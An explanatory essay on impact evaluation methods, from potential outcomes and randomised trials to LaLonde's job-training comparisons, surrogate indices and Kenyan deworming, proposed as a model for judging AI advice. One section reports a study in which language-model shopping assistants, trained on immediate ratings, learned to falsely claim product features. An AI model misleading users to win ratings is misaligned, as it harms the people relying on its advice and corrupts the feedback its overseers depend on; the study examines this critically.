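# Impact evaluation in development aid and public policy as a precedent for judging AI advice

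## Why the outcome alone does not show whether advice was good

Impact evaluation studies what a programme, policy or piece of advice caused. An evaluator compares how people, firms or countries fared with how they would have fared without it. Economists and statisticians developed most of the methods by studying job training, cash benefits, schooling and health. Their use in development work has grown quickly. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports in *By the Numbers* that evaluations by researchers in its network rose from 103 in 2003 to 2,566 in 2025 and covered 124 countries. AI systems now give people advice on running a business, growing crops and treating patients. Evaluators can use the same methods to find out whether that advice helps, though AI brings some difficulties that a cash benefit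 does not.

### One recommendation and two possible futures

In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper asks a chatbot how to win back customers, and the chatbot recommends cutting prices by a tenth. The shopkeeper does so, and six months later the shop's monthly profit has fallen from $400 to $260.

The shop's accounts show that earnings fell from $400 to $260 a month, but not whether the advice caused the fall. Suppose that a supermarket opened on the same road in the second month, and that at the old prices the shop would now be earning only $200. Then the advice added $60 a month, even though earnings fell. If instead no supermarket opened and the shop would have stayed at $400, the same advice cost the shopkeeper $140 a month.

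The accounts don't show the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same shop without the advice. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with the advice and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and call the pair "potential outcomes" because only one of them happens. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), which is 260 − 200 = 60 dollars with the supermarket and 260 − 400 = −140 dollars without it. Comparing profit before and after the price cut uses the old profit as Y(0), which is justified only if nothing else that affects profit changed in the meantime.

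Even perfect records cannot supply the missing Y(0) for a single shop. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, extends the point to virtually all decisions, from a teenager's choice to finish school to a government's choice to introduce a minimum wage. Evaluators can estimate an average effect over many cases, provided they find a group whose outcomes can credibly stand in for the missing Y(0).

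### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Shops that did not use the chatbot can be a misleading guide to how its users would have done without it, because shopkeepers decide for themselves whether to ask for advice, and those whose business is going badly may be the most likely to ask. The table illustrates this with four invented shops. It gives monthly profit in dollars, including the potential outcomes that no real evaluator would have.

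| Shop | Uses the chatbot? | Y(1), with advice | Y(0), without advice | Treatment effect | Profit in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 260 | 200 | +60 | 260 |
| B | Yes | 340 | 300 | +40 | 340 |
| C | No | 520 | 500 | +20 | 500 |
| D | No | 600 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The advice raised the profit of both shops that used it, by $50 on average. In the accounts, however, users earn $300 on average and non-users $550, a raw gap of −$250. An analyst with only these figures would conclude that the chatbot reduces profit.

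The discrepancy has an exact form. Write E[ … | users] for an average among users. Users' actual outcomes are their Y(1) and non-users' actual outcomes are their Y(0), so the raw gap is E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users]. Adding and subtracting the users' own average Y(0) gives:

Raw gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + ( E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] )

The term before the plus sign is the treatment effect on users. The term in round brackets is selection bias, the error that arises when those who receive or follow something already differed from those who did not. Without any advice, shops A and B would have averaged $250 and shops C and D $550, so the selection bias is −$300. Adding this to the treatment effect of $50 gives the observed difference of −$250.

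Selection bias can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. Yang (2026), in *Selection Bias and Randomized Controlled Trial*, gives an example of four people, two of whom received a treatment. The raw gap between the two pairs is 1.5, but the treatment's true effect is only 1. The other 0.5 is bias, because the treated pair would have done better anyway. Economists have long had the same worry about estimates of how much schooling raises earnings. In the US census data discussed in the Royal Swedish Academy's paper, an extra year of school goes with about 7 percent higher earnings, but people who do well in school may have abilities that would have led them to earn more anyway. Analysts can adjust for characteristics they have recorded, such as a shop's size or location, but they seldom have a record of how worried or capable its owner was.

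### What a lottery does

Suppose instead that chance decides which two of the four shops get the advice, and that every shop that gets it follows it. There are six ways to pick two shops out of four. Across the six, the gap in average profit between the advised pair and the other pair comes out at −250, −60, 30, 30, 120 and 310 dollars. The average of these is 30, exactly the average treatment effect over all four shops. (It is lower than the $50 for A and B because the lottery also brings in C and D, which have less to gain.)

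This is the logic of the randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered a programme or advice. A struggling shop is as likely to land in one group as in the other, so selection bias from both measured and unmeasured traits is zero on average. A single draw can still be lopsided. One of the six draws picks A and B and reproduces the misleading −250. With several hundred shops in each group, draws that lopsided become very rare.

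The apparent ranking can also be wrong in real programmes, as it was with the invented shops. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* (Gueron, 2015) describes the National Supported Work Demonstration, which from 1975 offered a year of structured, paid work to Americans with poor job prospects. Gueron was research director and later president of MDRC, which managed the project. About two years after a lottery had assigned people to the programme or a control group, 62.6 percent of the young school dropouts in the programme had recently had a job, the highest rate of any group in it. The lowest was 49.1 percent, among single mothers who had been on welfare for a long time. But the rate for dropouts in the control group was also 62.6 percent, so the programme had added nothing for them, while the rate for mothers in the control group was only 40.6 percent. The mothers' gain of 8.5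 percentage points was the only one in the study that the researchers could distinguish from chance. A manager who looked only at participants' employment rates would have kept the programme for dropouts and closed the one for mothers.

Gueron also stresses that anyone can follow the arithmetic, which is subtracting one average from another. Earlier evaluations of American welfare programmes had too often ended with experts arguing about method, so policymakers could treat the research as one more form of advocacy.

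A lottery does not establish external validity, which is whether a result found in one place, time or version holds in another. Many things also cannot be assigned by lot, so economists look for an instrumental variable to imitate randomisation. This is something that changes who is treated but affects the outcome only through the treatment.

### From the offer to the outcome

A shopkeeper who is offered advice may ignore it, or use it and still change nothing. The outcome comes later and also reflects everything else that happened in between. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Development and Poverty Alleviation* (2019) distinguishes "endpoints", the outcomes one ultimately cares about, from the "behavioral midpoints" on the way to them. Cheap remedies for many childhood diseases have existed for decades, but millions of children in poor countries still die of those diseases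 each year. Much of the research on the problem is therefore about why clinics do not provide the remedies, or why parents do not seek them.

The chain from access to profit also dilutes effects. In a hypothetical trial with 2,000 shops, a lottery gives half of them access to the chatbot, and 40 percent of those shops use it (the take-up rate). Half of the users cut their prices because of what they read, which raises each one's profit by $50 a month. The average gain across all 1,000 shops with access is 0.4 × 0.5 × $50 = $10 a month. When profits differ between shops by hundreds of dollars, a trial can easily miss a gain of that size. Statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, is therefore a constant worry in trials of advice.

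Evaluators can also take measurements before the final outcome. A process measure captures how well something was done, for example through experts' ratings of the advice or the resulting decision. It is quick, and it doesn't penalize the adviser when a sensible recommendation turns out badly through bad luck. But the experts may be wrong about what works, and even excellent advice has no effect if no one acts on it. Some researchers use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, which is only as reliable as its ability to predict that outcome.

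Two different effects come out of the same trial. The effect of the offer is the average difference between everyone offered the advice and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it; in the example it is $10. (The literature calls it the intention-to-treat effect.) The effect of use is the effect on those who use the advice because it was offered. If non-users gain nothing, the $10 must come entirely from the 40 percent who used the chatbot, so:

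Effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ take-up = 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 dollars

Comparing the users directly with the control group is not legitimate, because users chose to use the chatbot and the comparison would reintroduce selection bias.

The division rests on several assumptions. Chance must have decided who got the offer. One shop's offer must not change another shop's profit. This is doubtful if a price cut draws customers away from a neighbour in the control group, because the neighbour's loss would make the advice look better than it is. No shop in the control group must use the chatbot. If some do, the divisor becomes the difference in take-up between the two groups, and one must also assume that the offer discourages nobody from using it. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 that when people respond differently to the same treatment, such a calculation gives the average effect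 on those who took up the treatment because of the offer, which economists call the local average treatment effect. This average excludes shopkeepers who would have used the chatbot anyway and those who never would have.

The assumption that most often causes trouble is that the offer does nothing for people who do not take it up. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998), in *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, trace the formula to work by several groups in the early 1980s and show how partial use makes it inaccurate. Suppose the 60 percent of shopkeepers counted as non-users each read one answer before giving up and gained $5 from it. The average effect of the offer is now $10 + $3 = $13, and dividing by 0.4 gives $32.50, although the true effect on the full users is still $25. The error grows as take-up falls. Heckman and colleagues point out that the official evaluation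 of a large American job training programme used the formula even though many dropouts had received some services before leaving.

Which effect matters depends on who is asking. A ministry deciding whether to fund an advice line needs to know the effect of offering the advice, because it cannot make anyone listen. A shopkeeper deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice needs to know something closer to the effect of using it. The effect of the offer can be especially misleading about safety, a point that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences takes from the medical literature. If advice loses each user $25 a month but only 4 percent of the people offered it use it, the average loss across everyone offered it is $1, which makes the advice look harmless.

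### Where the methods came from

Agricultural researchers began using randomised trials on crops about a century ago, and medicine adopted them widely after the Second World War. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the US government sponsored four large randomised experiments with a negative income tax, a guaranteed minimum income that shrinks as earnings rise, to find out how much such payments would reduce work. The first began in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1968, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*.

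Those experiments varied payments and tax rates, which researchers could control closely. Supported Work was harder, because community organisations had to run a complicated programme and turn eligible people away by lottery. Many expected the organisations to refuse. Gueron says they eventually agreed mostly because their funding depended on it, but also because of the argument that a lottery was fair when there were too few places for everyone and no one yet knew whether the programme helped. Two economists on the advisory committee, Robert Solow and Robert Lampman, had pushed for randomisation. They expected the effects to be small and wanted a design strong enough to detect them.

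Development economists turned to randomised trials in the 1990s. Michael Kremer and colleagues began a series of them in Kenyan schools in the middle of the decade. In 1997 Mexico launched Progresa, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85 percent of the time and family members received preventive health care. The government could not reach all eligible communities at once, so those that joined early could be compared with those still waiting. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Financial Incentives on School Participation in Mexico*, 320 of the 506 communities in the evaluation entered the programme in 1998 and the rest almost two years later. Enrolment among fourteen-year-old boys rose by 14 percentage points. The programme had no significant effect on enrolment among ten-year-old boys, because nearly all of them were already in school.

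According to Parker and Vogl (2023), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?*, the good results helped Progresa to grow and other governments to copy it, and such programmes now exist in more than 60 countries. But enrolment was only an intermediate outcome, because the programme was also meant to make children less poor as adults. The randomised comparison lasted only 18 months before the remaining communities joined, so to study adult outcomes Parker and Vogl had to compare age groups across municipalities that Progresa had reached early or late. They found that women with full childhood exposure earned more, by about 40 percent of average earnings. The results for men were weaker and harder to separate from trends already under way.

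According to J-PAL's *About Us*, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded J-PAL at MIT in 2003. They made randomised evaluation almost an industry. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer received the Nobel prize in economics in 2019. Two years later the prize went to Angrist, Imbens and David Card for work on answering causal questions when researchers cannot randomise themselves.

### Why the question arises for AI

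Developers train and grade AI models mostly on judgements they can get at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people or other models rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the result within minutes. Advice on prices has no comparable check, because its consequences arrive months later and are mixed with the effects of a new supermarket.

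In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what can go wrong when advice is rated too early. They trained small language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers, who could learn a product's features only by asking. A customer who bought something that lacked a required feature scored −1, one who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. When training used ratings from the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true score fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the raters first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, both satisfaction and the true score rose. The experiment shows how early ratings can reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in the systems people use in 2026,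 because the models were small and another model played both the customers and the raters.

Waiting for the outcome does not solve everything either. Liang and colleagues knew what each purchase was worth because they had written the product list themselves. If the chatbot's developers had waited six months before asking the shopkeeper for a rating, they would have heard about a fall from $400 to $260, and might have trained the model to stop giving advice that had added $60.

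Randomised trials of AI exist, and they differ in kind from the usual benchmarks. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that a benchmark scores a model's output against a fixed set of test questions, whereas a trial assigns people to have access to AI or not and measures what changes for them. Most such trials still measure only early steps in the chain from access to final outcome. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which Yang uses as a teaching example, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished a writing task ten minutes sooner and got better grades from experienced evaluators. This is sound evidence of how access affects speed and a process measure, the evaluators' grades, but the experiment did not test whether the press releases and reports would have served their purpose.

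Measuring the later effects of AI advice creates new problems for randomized trials. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of language models. The trials they discussed had a median sample of 110 people, which is small for detecting a diluted effect on a late outcome. Models can change during a study, so that people who join in the spring receive a different treatment from those who join in the autumn, under the same name. One expert complained that readers confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it in a few years, after more practice. Control groups are also a problem, because their members can very easily open an AI system on their own. A trial of the pricing chatbot might then compare it with whatever free assistant the other shopkeepers already have on their phones, and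 finding no difference could mean that both gave useful advice or that neither did.

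## American job training: testing substitutes for a control group and for a long wait

Unlike Supported Work, the other job training programmes that the US government sponsored in the 1960s and 1970s did not choose trainees by lottery. Their evaluators compared trainees with people from national surveys and adjusted for differences between the two groups, but they could not tell whether the adjustments worked. Supported Work made it possible to check, because an evaluator could set aside its real control group, apply the usual methods, and compare the resulting estimates with the trial's. Economists later used another randomised programme, California's GAIN, to check a method of estimating long-term effects from short-term ones.

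### Hiding the control group

The economist Robert LaLonde ran the first of these checks in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He began with the trial's own result. In 1978, after leaving the programme, 297 male trainees earned $5,976 on average and 425 men in the control group earned $5,090, so the programme had raised annual earnings by $886. For women on welfare, the gain in 1979 was $851. All these figures are in 1982 dollars.

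He then replaced the control group with men from two surveys. One was the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows American households over many years. The other was the Current Population Survey (CPS), which a research firm had matched to Social Security earnings records. The table gives the resulting estimates of the programme's effect on men's 1978 earnings, in dollars.

| Comparison group | Men | Their 1975 earnings | Raw gap | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | Adjusted for everything recorded |
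|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group from the lottery | 425 | 3,027 | +886 | +798 | +847 | +662 |
| PSID | 2,493 | 19,056 | −15,578 | −8,067 | +425 | −1,228 |
| CPS | 15,992 | 13,650 | −8,870 | −4,416 | +1,714 | −805 |

A raw comparison with the PSID would have suggested that Supported Work lowered men's earnings by over $15,000 a year. The men in the surveys were about nine or ten years older than the trainees, had more schooling and were far more likely to be married. Before the programme, they had earned at least four times as much as the trainees. Adjusting for age, schooling and race removed only about half of the error.

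Comparing growth in earnings gives a more plausible but still inaccurate estimate. The trainees' earnings rose by $2,910 between 1975 and 1978 and those of the CPS men by $1,196, so this method attributes the difference of $1,714 to the programme. It assumes that the trainees' earnings would also have risen by $1,196 without the programme, but the control group's rose by $2,063. People often join a training programme after an unusually bad year and would have recovered somewhat anyway. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. When LaLonde also allowed for age, since young workers' earnings grow faster, the CPS estimate dropped to $195 and the PSID estimate to −$749.

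Choosing survey members who looked more like the trainees did not make the estimates reliable either. With 128 PSID men who had been out of work when surveyed, the raw gap was $697, close to the true effect. Adjusting for age, schooling and race should have improved the estimate, but it changed it to −$509.

Evaluators can check a comparison by applying the same method to earnings from before the programme, where the true effect must be zero, and discarding any comparison that shows an effect. This would have ruled out many of LaLonde's estimates, but not all the bad ones. He found 118 women in the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in 1976. Their 1975 earnings averaged $937, against $895 for the female trainees, so this comparison would have passed the test. By 1979 the trainees earned about $3,000 more than these women, roughly three and a half times the programme's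 real effect. Over those four years, earnings grew by $2,942 among women in the lottery's control group but by only $665 among the PSID women, a difference that an evaluator could not have foreseen from the 1975 records.

Models that also tried to predict who would join came somewhat closer but still gave a wide range of answers. LaLonde concluded that existing non-lottery evaluations of training programmes might contain "large and unknown biases". The trial's figure for men was imprecise, with a standard error of more than $470, but this is far too small to explain gaps of thousands of dollars.

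### Matching on the propensity score

LaLonde's methods may have failed because they used thousands of survey members who resembled no trainee. In *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* (1998), Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba proposed using only the few who were similar to the trainees. Because of Ashenfelter's dip, they wanted two years of earnings from before the programme, so they kept only the 185 male trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings they could obtain. Researchers still use this subsample to try out new methods. In this subsample, the trial shows a gain of $1,794, while raw comparisons with the CPS and the PSID show losses of $8,498 and $15,205 respectively.

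The obvious way to match is to find, for each trainee, a survey member with exactly the same characteristics. This soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 types and twenty into more than a million, and most types of trainee will have no exact counterpart. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin found a way round this in 1983. They proved that if comparing people with the same characteristics removes the bias, then so does comparing people with the same propensity score, which is the probability of being in the programme given those characteristics. Dehejia and Wahba, in *Propensity Score-Matching Methods for Nonexperimental Causal Studies*, describe the procedure in detail. In outline:

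1. Collect what the records show about each person before the programme, such as age, schooling, marital status and earnings in 1974 and 1975. Call these characteristics X.
2. Pool the trainees (W = 1) with the survey members (W = 0) and fit a statistical model of the propensity score, p(X) = Pr(W = 1 | X).
3. Check that trainees and survey members with similar scores also have similar ages, schooling and past earnings. If they don't, change the model and check again. This step does not use the 1978 earnings, so the evaluator cannot steer towards a preferred answer.
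4. Match each trainee to the survey member with the nearest score.
5. Subtract the match's 1978 earnings from the trainee's and average the differences over all trainees.

Suppose a trainee with a score of 0.40 earned $6,000 in 1978. One man in the survey has a score of 0.41 and earned $4,500, and another has a score of 0.02 and earned $15,000. The first man is the match because his score is closer, and the trainee's extra $1,500 in earnings goes into the average. The second man is left out, though he would have lowered the estimate in a raw comparison.

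The method needs two conditions. The first is unconfoundedness, written W ⊥ Y(0) | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who joined and those who did not must have the same prospects without the programme. This condition fails if trainees were more determined than survey members with the same records. The second is overlap, p(X) < 1, meaning every type of trainee also exists among the non-trainees.

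The trainees' scores overlapped poorly with those of the survey members. Of the 15,992 men in the CPS group, 11,168 had a lower score than any trainee. When Dehejia and Wahba could match one survey member to several trainees, they used 119 CPS men and 56 PSID men. The estimated gain was $1,360 with the CPS and $1,890 with the PSID, compared with $1,794 in the trial. When they used each survey member only once, the CPS estimate was still $1,559, but the PSID had too few good matches and its estimate was −$916.

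### How far to trust the matches

Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd were not persuaded. In *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, they reported that the results depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which trainees were in the sample. When they tried the method on LaLonde's original 297 men and on a smaller group of 108, it did not reproduce the trial's results for either group.

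Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that they had reused score models built for a different sample, which left characteristics such as education and race unbalanced. He built a new model for each combination of trainees and survey, then swapped the models between samples to check how much the estimates changed. The table shows the estimated gains in dollars.

| Sample of trainees | Trial | CPS, own model | PSID, own model | CPS, swapped models | PSID, swapped models |
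|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's (297 men) | 886 | 880 | 863 | −1,419 and −473 | −37 and 247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's (185) | 1,794 | 1,589 | 1,869 | 1,283 and 1,867 | 1,313 and 1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's (108) | 2,717 | 2,705 | 2,711 | −77 and 184 | 417 and 1,494 |

With their own models, the first and last samples give estimates within $23 of the trial's. Agreement that close must be largely luck, because the estimates have standard errors of roughly $800 to $1,500. The results from the swapped models are more informative. Dehejia accepted that a careful researcher without a trial would have trusted matching only in the middle sample, where the estimates were stable. Smith and Todd took the instability elsewhere as evidence against the claim that matching is generally reliable, while Dehejia thought it a merit of the method that unstable estimates show when it is not working.

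That defence holds only if a stable answer is also a correct one. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) tested this by applying ten methods, several of them using machine learning, to the Dehejia and Wahba subsample. With the CPS group, every method except the raw comparison estimated a gain, and several came close to the trial's $1,794. After people without a good counterpart in the other group were removed, the methods agreed more closely, and their estimates centred on the trial's figure for the remaining men, $1,911. With the PSID group, the methods also came to agree after this trimming, but they estimated a loss, while the trial showed a gain of $306 for the same trainees. The margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the difference. In LaLonde's larger sample, most of the estimates were also negative.

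Imbens and Xu then ran LaLonde's check on earlier earnings, now called a placebo test. They took 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the other characteristics, including earnings in 1974. The programme could not have changed what people earned before it began, and the trial data showed an effect near zero. With either survey as the comparison group, every method showed a large loss. The trainees therefore differed from similar-looking survey members in some way that the other variables missed. The main analysis does adjust for 1975 earnings, which may account for that difference, but nobody could know that without a trial. The average effect also hid errors in the estimates for trainees with particular characteristics. Those estimates ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102 using the full CPS group, but from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817 in the trial.

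They conclude that methods without random assignment can sometimes reproduce a trial's results, and that evaluators now have better ways to judge when. Their example is a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts, which recorded six years of earnings before the win and passed its placebo tests easily. When such tests fail, as they did for Supported Work, agreement among ten methods shows only that all ten are measuring the same gap between groups, not that the gap is a treatment effect.

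### Predicting nine years from six quarters

Even with a lottery, an evaluator may have to wait many years for the outcome that matters. Researchers followed Kenyan children for twenty years after a deworming programme, but a government usually has to decide sooner. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate a programme's long-term effect from several early measurements, and tests it on a programme whose long-term effect had already been measured.

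Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme to help welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s MDRC, the organisation that had managed Supported Work, ran a randomised trial of GAIN in six counties. Riverside County had the most celebrated results. Its staff urged people to take any job they could get, whereas other counties put more weight on training. Researchers followed 4,405 people in Riverside's programme group and 1,040 in its control group for nine years. Over that period the programme raised the share of people in work in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

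Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's late outcomes and asked how early one could have estimated these effects. They took 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and fitted a model that predicted a person's employment over the whole nine years from employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, together with background characteristics. They did not tell the model who in those counties had been in the programme. Its prediction is the surrogate index:

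μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late outcome, S the early outcomes and X the background characteristics. The researchers calculated the index for everyone in Riverside and subtracted the control group's average from the programme group's. As a simplified example, suppose that elsewhere each extra quarter in work during the first six is associated with employment 5 percentage points higher over nine years. If a new programme adds 1.2 such quarters, its estimated long-term effect is 1.2 × 5 = 6 percentage points.

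The lottery ensures that the two groups in Riverside are comparable, but the prediction rests on two further assumptions:

- Surrogacy, W ⊥ Y | S, X within the trial. Among people with the same early outcomes and background, those in the programme and those in the control group must have the same long-term prospects. Everything the programme does for the late outcome has to show up in the early ones.
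- Comparability, P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P records whether a person belongs to the new trial or to the older data. People with the same early outcomes and background must have the same prospects in both places.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as requirements that the relationship between early and late outcomes stay the same. Surrogacy requires it to be the same with and without the treatment, and comparability requires it to be the same in the old data and the new. An evaluator who is still waiting for the late outcome cannot test either requirement.

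The next table shows how the estimates for Riverside changed as the researchers used more early data. The middle column shows a simple alternative, the average of the effects seen so far, which is based on the assumption that they will last. The nine-year effect measured in the trial was 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
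| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simple average was nearly double that result. Riverside's effect was large at first and then faded. The index used the other counties' data to adjust for how much early employment usually lasts, and the simple average made no such adjustment. For earnings, the index gave $239 a quarter, close to the actual $249, and the simple average gave $327.

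Athey and colleagues had the late outcomes, so they could also test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed, since later employment was 5.2 points higher for people in the programme than for controls with the same early record. With six quarters, this difference shrank to 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain. Comparability did not hold. Even with six quarters of data, later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early record, a difference too large to put down to chance. This did little harm because, under the paper's formula for the bias, a shortfall that is the same for everyone in Riverside lowers the averages of both groups equally and drops out of the difference between them. A shortfall that varied with people's early success would not cancel out.

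The result is encouraging, but an evaluator in 1990 would not have known that six quarters of data were enough and three were not. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that researchers have already checked against long trials of similar programmes.

### A better early result and a worse outcome

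When surrogacy fails, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. In a hypothetical trial, 200 shops are randomly split into two equal groups, and one group gets advice to cut prices. The early measure is whether sales are high after a month, and the final outcome is monthly profit after a year. For simplicity, all shops in the same group with the same early sales result earn the same profit.

| | Shops with high sales | Profit of each | Shops with low sales | Profit of each | Average profit |
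|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 40 | $500 | 60 | $300 | $380 |
| With advice | 70 | $380 | 30 | $280 | $350 |

The advice raises the number of shops with high sales from 40 to 70, and in both groups shops with high sales make more profit. Among unadvised shops, average profit is $500 for those with high sales and $300 for those with low sales. An evaluator relying on these figures would predict an average of 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 300 = $440 for the advised group, a gain of $60. The advice actually lowers average profit by $30. Sales from discounts bring in less profit than other sales, and the early measure does not distinguish between them.

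Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the early measure must go with better final outcomes, the treatment must improve the early measure across its whole range, and among people with the same early value, the treated must have final outcomes at least as good as those of the untreated. The shop example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the advised shops earn less at either level of sales. The third condition is the hardest to check in practice because it requires data on the final outcome. Ratings of clinicians' decisions, a process measure, carry the same risk if recovery also depends on things the raters do not see.

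The paradox can arise even if the early measure causes success. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) traces it to an unmeasured factor that affects both the early and the final outcome. Suppose higher sales help most shops but ruin those with too few staff, and the advice raises sales mainly in the understaffed ones. Then the advice raises average sales, and higher sales raise average profit, but the advice lowers average profit. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), researchers have also worked out limits on the share of individuals for whom a good early result could hide harm.

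### Newer tests of the shortcut

Companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale, because many of their experiments last only a week or two. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months and found no detectable difference between the two estimates after the first month. Targeting customers based on early revenue alone did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports how companies handle the problem, found that practitioners also use "surrogate index" to mean something much cruder, the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. The right factor for employment in Riverside after six quarters would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have known that at the time.

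*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyzed the GAIN data using a different statistical method. Its index came closer to the true effect when the researchers used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and when they added earnings and welfare receipt to employment. This supports combining several measures, but using 32 quarters of data to predict an outcome at 36 quarters shortens the wait by only a year.

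The standard surrogate index did worse on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans that also had a large randomised evaluation. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) used early outcomes to estimate the programme's effects on earnings and employment in the fourth year. The trial had found clear gains in both, but the standard index substantially underestimated them, and adding more background variables did not help. Participants had spent the early period in training instead of at work, so their early earnings were low. The paper attributes the error mainly to unmeasured ability, which raises both early and late earnings and so distorts the relationship between them. Surrogacy may also have failed more directly, because a young person who earns little while learning a trade has better prospects than one who earns little because they cannot find work. Riverside was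 an easier case for an index built on early employment, because its programme worked by getting people into jobs quickly.

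## Deworming in Kenya: following an effect for twenty years

The Primary School Deworming Project began giving schoolchildren in western Kenya cheap pills against intestinal worms in 1998. Researchers have interviewed a sample of the former pupils roughly 10, 15 and 20 years later, which let them measure adult earnings instead of predicting them from early results. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about how much the results prove.

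### Seventy-five schools in three groups

ICS, the Dutch charity that ran the project, lacked the money and staff to start in all 75 schools at once, so it phased them in, as Miguel and Kremer (2004) explain in *Worms*. The researchers sorted the schools into a list and put every third school in the same group. Group 1 began treatment in 1998, Group 2 in 1999 and Group 3 in 2001. Groups 2 and 3 were therefore the untreated comparison in 1998, and only Group 3 was in 1999. Critics call the trial "quasi-randomized" because the schools were assigned by counting down a list rather than by lottery. The groups were similar in most respects, though pupils in Group 1 reported somewhat worse health at the start.

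In the Group 1 schools, 92 percent of the pupils tested had at least one kind of worm, and 37 percent had a moderate or heavy infection, which can cause anaemia, stomach pain and listlessness. Nurses gave out one drug every six months against hookworm, roundworm and whipworm. Where schistosomiasis was common, mostly near Lake Victoria, they gave a second drug once a year. The project excluded girls aged 13 and over for fear that the drugs might cause birth defects. Of the other pupils in Group 1, 78 percent received treatment in 1998.

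### Why untreated children gained too

The pills kill the worms in a child's body but give no protection against new ones. Infected children spread worm eggs through soil and lake water, so treating one child makes others less likely to be infected. The next table shows the share of pupils with a moderate or heavy infection in early 1999, when Group 1 had been treated and Group 2 had not. It separates the Group 2 pupils by whether they took the pills later that year.

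| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pills when offered | 24% | 51% |
| Did not take the pills when offered | 34% | 55% |

Infection was 27 points lower among pupils who took the pills and 21 points lower among those who did not. If the researchers had given pills to some pupils and placebos to their classmates, they would have compared infection rates of roughly 24 and 34 percent and concluded that the pills prevented infection in only 10 pupils out of 100. Miguel and Kremer argue that earlier trials underestimated the effect of deworming in this way, and they assigned treatment to whole schools to avoid the problem. Their estimate for untreated pupils is less secure than the one for whole schools, because families decided who took the pills and the rules on parental consent became stricter in 1999.

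These spillovers also mean that dividing the effect of offering the pills by the share of pupils who took them does not give the effect of taking them, because pupils who did not take the pills gained too.

### More time in school, but no better marks

School registers were unreliable, so ICS staff made unannounced visits and recorded who was there. In the first year, 84.1 percent of the eligible pupils in Group 1 were present, about nine points more than in the other two groups. Group 2's attendance was 3.7 points lower than Group 3's in 1998, before treatment, and 5.5 points higher in 1999, when Group 2 received the pills and Group 3 did not. Over both years, Miguel and Kremer estimated that deworming cut absence by at least a quarter, and that an extra year of school attendance through deworming cost $3.50.

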